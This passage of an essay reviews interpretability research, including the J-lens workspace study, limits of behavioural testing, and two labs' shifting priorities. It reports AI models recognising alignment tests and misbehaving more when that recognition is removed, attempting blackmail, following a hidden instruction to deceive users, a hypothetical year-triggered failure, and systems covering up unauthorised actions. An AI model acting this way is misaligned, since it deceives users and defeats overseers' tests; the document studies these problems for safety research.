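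It is less clear how much agents gain from looking inside a model. Barez and colleagues cite a study in which tools such as activation oracles gave agents no clear advantage over questioning the model. But in Anthropic's audits, agents succeeded more often with a natural language autoencoder. The benefit probably depends on whether questioning the model would reveal the answer anyway.

So far, agents are most useful for running standard experiments, sorting through examples and drafting hypotheses. They save less time on interpreting the results. If an agent labelled every neuron in Qwen3-8B and was right 79% of the time, about 93,000 of its labels would be wrong, with no indication of which ones. Most of these tests used older, less capable models, so the error rate has probably fallen, but researchers still need a way to find the remaining errors without repeating all the work. Agents don't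 remove the problem of interactions either. Even with a thousand times as much computing power, testing pairs would still take more than 14 months, down from 1,200 years.

### When part of an explanation is enough

A partial explanation is enough when researchers can confirm the result in some other way. The descriptions that helped explain Claude's Russian answers covered very little of the model, but researchers used them to find training data they could inspect directly. Someone who edits a classifier to remove a gender bias can check the edit by measuring the classifier's accuracy on balanced data. Nanda and his team at Google DeepMind now focus on specific problems where they can measure progress like this. A monitor that catches 80% of some kind of misbehaviour is also useful, as long as nobody treats the absence of an alarm as proof of safety.

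Ruling out a behaviour is much harder, because the mechanism could be in the part of the model that nobody has explained. Even a correct explanation of 99% of the neurons in Qwen3-8B would leave about 4,400 unexplained, and the Llama model needs only six neurons to choose words that fit after "an". Barez and colleagues suggest that false confidence from a partial explanation may be the most insidious risk of interpretability research.

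Testing the model's behaviour doesn't make up for an incomplete analysis if the failures are rare enough. If a million random prompts produce no failures, researchers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about three in a million. A model that answers a billion similar prompts a day could still fail 3,000 times a day. Showing that the rate is below one in a trillion would take about three trillion tests.

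A failure that is rare in testing can also become common when circumstances change. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. Tests in earlier years would miss the problem unless someone thought to make the model believe it was 2032. Hilton argues that examining a model's internals is a more promising way to estimate the probability of such failures than sampling its answers. His team has tested methods for doing this on language models with one to four layers.

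## Finding a better way to frame the problem

When Anthropic announced *Towards Monosemanticity* in 2023, its researchers predicted that the next main obstacle to interpreting large language models would be "engineering rather than science". They had just split a tiny transformer's activations into thousands of mostly interpretable latents and wanted to do the same with much larger models. Earlier that year, *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) had also treated superposition as the first problem to solve and scaling as a later one.

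The forecast was right that the method would scale, but the science was less settled than it implied. By 2024, researchers had trained dictionaries with tens of millions of latents on a commercial model, and Nanda reports that nothing broke when people applied the method to frontier models. His team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), but felt that it had learned little in the first six months about whether SAEs could give a readable account of any activation. The team had been comparing designs by how sparsely and accurately they rebuilt activations, without knowing how much accuracy was enough. Feature absorption was a harder problem still, because better optimisation doesn't remove it.

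### What more computing can't decide

Someone has to define the "best" way to divide up a network before a computer can search for it. More computing power also doesn't help much when many explanations fit equally well. The tiny XOR network had more than 45,000 perfect explanations, and a faster computer would have listed them sooner without helping to choose between them.

Researchers can sometimes resolve a puzzle by asking a different question about the same data. *Towards Monosemanticity* describes many latents for "the", including one that responds to the word mainly in writing about materials science. This seems a strange thing for a one-layer model to detect, but the latent makes sense as a way to adjust the model's predictions. It raises the probability of next words such as "magnetic", "coupling" and "scattering", which materials scientists often write after "the".

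People who expect ordinary experiments to be enough also have good evidence. In 2026, newer models, better ways of ranking neurons, and AI agents that could run experiments let researchers learn to read many neurons without any new theory. Definitions often come late in other sciences. Geneticists mapped genes onto chromosomes decades before anyone knew what genes were made of. With enough agents, researchers could try thousands of ways of dividing up a network and keep whichever best predicts the effects of interventions.

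This is a serious proposal because predicting the effects of interventions is a better goal than reconstructing activations. But someone would still have to choose the interventions and inputs, and that choice can determine the result. For example, the 14 weight subcomponents that predicted a closing angle bracket worked well until researchers turned some of the others back on. Experiments on this scale would be most valuable for showing where the current framing fails. A new framing should then predict something researchers previously had no reason to expect.

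### A workspace inside the model

The most fully tested new framing comes from cognitive science. People can describe and reason about only a small part of what their brains are doing. Global workspace theory explains this by proposing that the brain contains many specialised processes that mostly work separately. Information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a shared workspace, which many of these processes can read but holds only a little at a time. Philosophers call this availability "access consciousness" and distinguish it from subjective experience.

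In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the paper that introduced the J-lens, Gurnee and colleagues looked for something similar in Claude models. They took no position on whether the models have experiences. They expected a workspace to hold information that a model can report, recall on request, use as a step in its reasoning and pass to many different operations. They also expected that routine processing could continue without the workspace.

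The J-lens starts from the Jacobian, a table of rates that gives the effect of a small change in each entry of one vector on each entry of another. Here the vectors are an activation h at position t in some layer and the final activation at t or a later position t′. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these tables over many positions in 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂(final activation at t′) / ∂(activation at t)

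Leaving out a rescaling step, the lens then scores every token in the vocabulary by

scores = W(Jh)

where W is the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its final activation into token scores. The highest-scoring tokens are the words that h tends to make the model say, now or later.

The average separates a general tendency to output a word from effects that depend on the context. Suppose that in four contexts, a small push along one direction raises the score for "spider" by 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, while a push along another changes it by 2, −2, 1 and −1. The first direction's effects average 0.5, while the second's are larger but average zero, so the lens links only the first to "spider". An older tool, the logit lens, skips the averaging and applies W directly to h. It gives similar results in the last few layers but is less reliable in earlier ones.

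Each token has its own direction. The J-space is the set of activations formed by adding positive amounts of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. The J-space part of an activation accounts for at most about 10% of the variance.

### Swapping an unspoken thought

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal, which the prompt never names. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. The researchers swapped the activation's components along the "spider" and "ant" directions and left the rest of the activation unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

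Across 50 questions of this kind, the swap produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model works out the animal before the answer. If the direction for "spider" already contained some of the direction for "8", the two swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

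The next experiment is more convincing because it doesn't use the lens to find the concept. For each unspoken step, Gurnee and colleagues averaged activations from prompts that imply it in different ways, then split the resulting direction into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part explained only about 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 cases, compared with 28% for the much larger remainder. When the researchers also kept the concept's J-space values at their normal levels, the remainder's success rate fell to 6%, so its effect had apparently come mostly from changing the J-space later on.

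The lens also adds something unexpected to the line-break study, which described the character count as a curve. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 text with a fixed line width and used the lens to replace every count in the forties with one in the sixties:

| Task | Number words in the lens | Before the swap | After the swap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continue the text | None | Breaks the line at about the right place | No change |
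| Give the length of a line | At 20 positions | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | At more than 20 positions | F | S |

The model needs the count for all three tasks, but only the two questions depend on the version in the J-space. Neither the list of features nor the curve gave researchers a reason to expect this. They found a similar pattern with the language of a passage. When they replaced Spanish with French in the J-space, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in Spanish.

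Removing the ten strongest J-space directions at each position also affected some tasks much more than others. The model classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions almost as well as before, but its accuracy on questions with an unspoken step fell to near zero when the researchers removed the directions across enough layers. Its performance on maths problems dropped less if it wrote out its working, presumably because it could read the intermediate results in its own text.

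### A prediction about training

If a model reasons with the same representations it uses for speech, changing what it would say about a situation should change how it acts there, even when nobody asks it to speak. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by interrupting Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through tasks with questions such as whether there were principles it should be thinking about. They trained it only on good answers to these questions, then tested it without interruptions.

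In one test, the model had to report on work in which an agent had invented a software bug. Training lowered the average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.25 to 0.07, and the lens showed more words such as "ethical" and "honestly" before the model answered. When the researchers removed 176 directions for words like these, the trained model's score rose to 0.22. Removing them from the untrained model left its score at 0.25. In a second test, a hidden instruction told the model to deceive the user. Training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing such directions raised it to only 0.23.

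Almost any theory would allow that training a model to write about honesty might make it more honest. The removals are better evidence for the workspace account, because they show that much of the improvement depends on the directions that account identifies.

### Objections and repairs to the lens

The lens finds directions that affect what a model says, so changing them is expected to change the model's reports. The account depends much more on the reasoning experiments. The distinction between flexible and automatic tasks is also a problem. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that one could define an automatic task as one that doesn't need the J-space, but this would make the claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space true by definition. They also admit that they can't yet predict which tasks will need it.

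The J-space seems almost empty in the first third of the model, but this may be because the lens works poorly there. One experiment tested this without the lens by mixing the vectors for two country names and following the mixture through the layers. In the early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the mixture. At about the depth where the J-space fills up, it began to settle on one country or the other. This supports a real change in the model at that depth, although a network could settle on one reading of an ambiguous word for reasons unrelated to a workspace.

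Each direction stands for a single token, so a concept such as "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. The lens also can't show how concepts relate to each other. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the same swap worked in only 76 of 192 cases, or 101 at double strength. It worked best for countries and worst for number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens may have the wrong directions for them.

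Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the brain version of the theory, questioned the team while it was still revising the paper. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe "several points of close similarity" between the J-space and the human workspace. One important difference is that the theory relies on signals looping back to earlier brain areas, whereas a transformer has no such loops within one pass. Gurnee and colleagues also haven't shown that the rest of the model consists of separate specialised processes. The experiments don't depend on calling the J-space "conscious", and Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which reproduces a small example on an open model, warns that doing so would be "getting ahead of ourselves".

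Other problems come from the averaging, which researchers have already improved. If a push raises the score for "spider" by 0.5 at 99 positions but a noisy calculation gives −40 at one more, the average drops to 0.095. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens, which groups similar activations, calculates a separate Jacobian for each group and learns how much weight to give each one. In practice, the weighting mostly discards groups that produce poor readings.

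The J++ lens also includes a change from the R-lens, which replaces ordinary gradients with layerwise relevance propagation. The RelP method for ranking neurons uses the same family of rules. The R-lens is meant to make readings from early layers more faithful, so it could help settle whether those layers are really empty. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report, as a preliminary result, that the J++ lens found intermediate steps more reliably in their tests than either earlier lens. The J++ lens corrects the measurements but keeps the framing, since it still reads activations one token at a time.

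### When it is safe to ignore details

The workspace account ignores most of what happens in a network. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) argues that leaving out this detail is the right direction, and that trying to explain networks from the bottom up is a mistake. Hendrycks and Hiscott see large networks as complex systems, like the weather, which people understand through large-scale patterns rather than by following every part. They recommend working from the top down, starting with how a whole network represents a concept such as honesty.

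This is a strong argument against trying to explain every weight. The engineering student also explains a microprocessor without mentioning individual transistors. But a safety researcher also needs to know that the ignored details can't cause trouble, and finding a large-scale pattern doesn't guarantee that.

Attempts to define a circuit face the same problem. The usual definition doesn't say what the units outside the circuit may be doing in the meantime. A stricter definition could say that a set of units C is a circuit for some behaviour if

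|result with C running normally and the other units set to r − result from the whole model| ≤ ε

for every input in a chosen collection and every allowed setting r. If r can only be the other units' average activations, small circuits often exist. If r can be anything at all, perhaps only the whole network will pass. A definition of this kind does make a new prediction, because it commits the researcher to the same result under settings that nobody has tried. But someone has to choose the inputs, the allowed settings and the permitted error ε, and different uses call for different choices.

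Average behaviour can be a poor guide to the effect of omitted units. Suppose a researcher leaves out 10,000 units, each of which can raise or lower a score by 0.001. Their total effect is typically about 0.1 if they raise or lower the score at random, but it is 10 if an unusual input makes them all change it in the same direction.

In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) want to put a limit on effects like this. They borrow renormalisation, a set of methods physicists use to find out which small details still matter at larger scales. For example, neighbours in a row of small magnets might tend to point the same way, with a correlation of 0.76. If a physicist removes every other magnet, the correlation between the new neighbours is 0.76², or about 0.58. Repeating this gives 0.33, 0.11 and then 0.012, at which point the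 physicist can treat the remaining magnets as nearly independent. In other systems, an effect grows at each step, so the physicist has to keep it in the description.

For neural networks, the aim is to guarantee that no change to the ignored components can alter a chosen behaviour by more than a stated amount. A larger learned dictionary may split a latent that represents scientists into separate latents for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. This approach predicts that if the network has learned real structure only down to a certain level of detail, splits beyond that level will describe the dictionary rather than the network.

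No tool yet exists for carrying out this plan. Physicists can often rely on distant parts of a system affecting each other only weakly, but nobody knows what distance should mean inside a neural network. Greenspan and colleagues suggest starting with a toy model whose data has a known hierarchy of features. They also warn that a component can seem to fade away at larger scales and still have a decisive effect. An auditor would be looking for that kind of component, so the guarantee would be very useful, but it may hold only in simple networks.

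### How complex a solution is

Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, starts from the fact that many different weight settings make a network behave the same way. It measures the complexity of a solution by a number λ. After a small random change to the weights, the chance that the loss stays within a small amount ε of its minimum is roughly proportional to ε^λ. A low λ means the weights can vary in many ways with little effect on the loss.

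For an idealised learner with n training examples, the theory compares solutions by

nL + λ log n

where L is the average loss and a lower total is better. Take a simple solution with a loss of 0.50 and λ = 10, and a more accurate one with a loss of 0.40 and λ = 100. With 1,000 examples, their totals are about 569 and 1,091, so the simple solution wins. With 10,000, they are about 5,092 and 4,921, and the accurate one wins. The changeover comes at about 8,100 examples.

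The theory therefore predicts that a network may switch abruptly to a different and more complex solution as the amount of data grows. Researchers can look for such switches by estimating λ at different points in training. This could show when a new mechanism forms, which a dictionary trained only on the finished network can't do. But λ is a single number and doesn't identify the mechanism. The formula also describes an ideal Bayesian learner, and ordinary training may not follow it. The theory has inspired work on how learning depends on data, which Greenspan and colleagues see as a natural complement to their own.

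### Two laboratories change their aims

While some researchers look for a new theory of networks, two leading laboratories have changed what they want from interpretability. Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that it would concentrate on specific safety problems. Nanda's main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had fallen to 0%, but it had also become much better at recognising tests. Without needing to reverse-engineer the model, Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this recognition and found that the rate rose to about 8%.

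The Google DeepMind team now judges its projects by proxy tasks, which are tests with a measurable result that should improve if a project is getting closer to its real goal. Its work on SAEs shows why. The researchers predicted that classifiers built from a few latents would work better on unfamiliar data. Tests showed this was mostly false, and Nanda says the team learned far more from such tests than from its reconstruction scores. He doesn't call full reverse engineering useless or rule out that it could work with more time, but in podcast host Robert Wiblin's summary of his view, the most ambitious version is "probably dead".

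Anthropic's team followed in December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to focus mainly on fully understanding models' mechanisms, by breaking networks into readable parts and describing how they interact. It now prioritizes work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and studying models at different levels of abstraction.

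Lindsey's reasons are more about urgency than disappointment. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Reading what a model writes may therefore reveal less in future. AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take, and investigators want to know why.

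The workspace paper contains an example of this kind of work. In a test where Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail someone, it never did in 180 trials, and it called the situation a test in its written reasoning 71% of the time. After Gurnee and colleagues removed J-space directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", that figure fell to 3%, and the model attempted blackmail 13 times. It still refused in most cases, so its good behaviour didn't depend only on recognising the test.

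One commenter on Nanda's post objected to the new aims, arguing that nobody could have predicted how Newton's or Darwin's work would change the world, and that asking researchers to justify their impact steers them away from discoveries of that size. Another replied that most progress comes from small improvements. A third, a long-time sceptic of mechanistic interpretability, called the outcome "entirely foreseeable".

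A post called *the pragmatic interpretability trap* objects more specifically that researchers now compare interpretability methods, which take extra work, with simpler methods that don't look inside the model. Projects then survive if they win these comparisons, whether or not they taught anyone how a model works. The post argues that researchers should commit either to understanding or to better results, and that natural language autoencoders achieve neither.

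That seems too harsh on natural language autoencoders, which helped to explain why Claude answered in Russian and improved agents' chances in an audit. The workspace paper also shows that one project can both add to understanding and be useful. Still, the objection is fair for ideas that need years to mature, such as renormalisation, which would lose almost any practical comparison today. It helps that many people are still working on the older aim. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers, including Bushnaq, Sharkey and Leo Gao. Shallow Review's *Other interpretability* counts only 30 to 60 across a group that includes both pragmatic work and new conceptual frameworks.

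### Where philosophy can help

People who disagree about whether a project has produced understanding may disagree about what an explanation is, a question philosophers have long studied. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose that neural networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract and understand. They define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations that are about the model itself, refer to things that really exist in it, describe how causes lead step by step to effects, and can be falsified.

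These conditions give researchers something more precise to argue about than whether an explanation is satisfying. A probe that predicts an answer without showing how the model reaches it isn't a full explanation under this definition, even if it is useful. An account that could fit any result also fails. The hardest condition to check is that an explanation refers to something real, because curves, features and weight subcomponents can all describe the same network.

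Philosophy has already helped with the workspace experiments. The distinction between access and subjective experience let Gurnee and colleagues ask which information Claude can report and reason with. Without it, they might have had to ask whether Claude is conscious, which no swap can settle. Philosophers can't supply the results, though, and a careful definition may still pick out nothing useful in a real network.

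### Trying out a new framing

A researcher who suspects that the current framing is wrong can start by collecting its failures. For example, Claude answered 91 to an addition problem where the explanation of how it adds predicted 92, and the J-lens gave poor results for number words. It's important to record such cases before choosing which examples to publish. A few scattered failures may be noise, but failures with something in common suggest what the framing has missed.

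Another science may already have a model of a similar problem. Borrowing a familiar word from it, such as "workspace" or "scale", explains nothing by itself. It is more useful to borrow the parts of the model that make predictions and to list the parts that don't carry over. Gurnee and colleagues took the ideas of limited capacity and many readers from the brain, but noted that transformers lack the brain's loops.

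Sometimes changing the unit or level of description is enough. Replacing "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours" made the Othello board easy to read, and describing neurons by what they write made some of them look much simpler. These changes take little effort, so it makes sense to try several before training a large new dictionary.

The next step is to build a toy case with a known answer. For the workspace account, this could be a small network that sends one piece of information through a shared channel to many later units and another through a private route to a single unit, with both affecting the output. If the J-lens detected both equally, it would be picking up influence on the output rather than a shared workspace.

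Finally, researchers should say what would prove the framing wrong before they run the main experiment. People who haven't seen any J-lens results could sort a hundred new tasks into flexible and automatic ones, and others could then remove the J-space and measure how much performance drops on each group. Similar drops in both groups would count heavily against the account. Gurnee and colleagues offer a looser prediction, that language models able to produce images could develop a visual part of the workspace. To test it properly, they would have to say which models they mean and how they would recognise that part.
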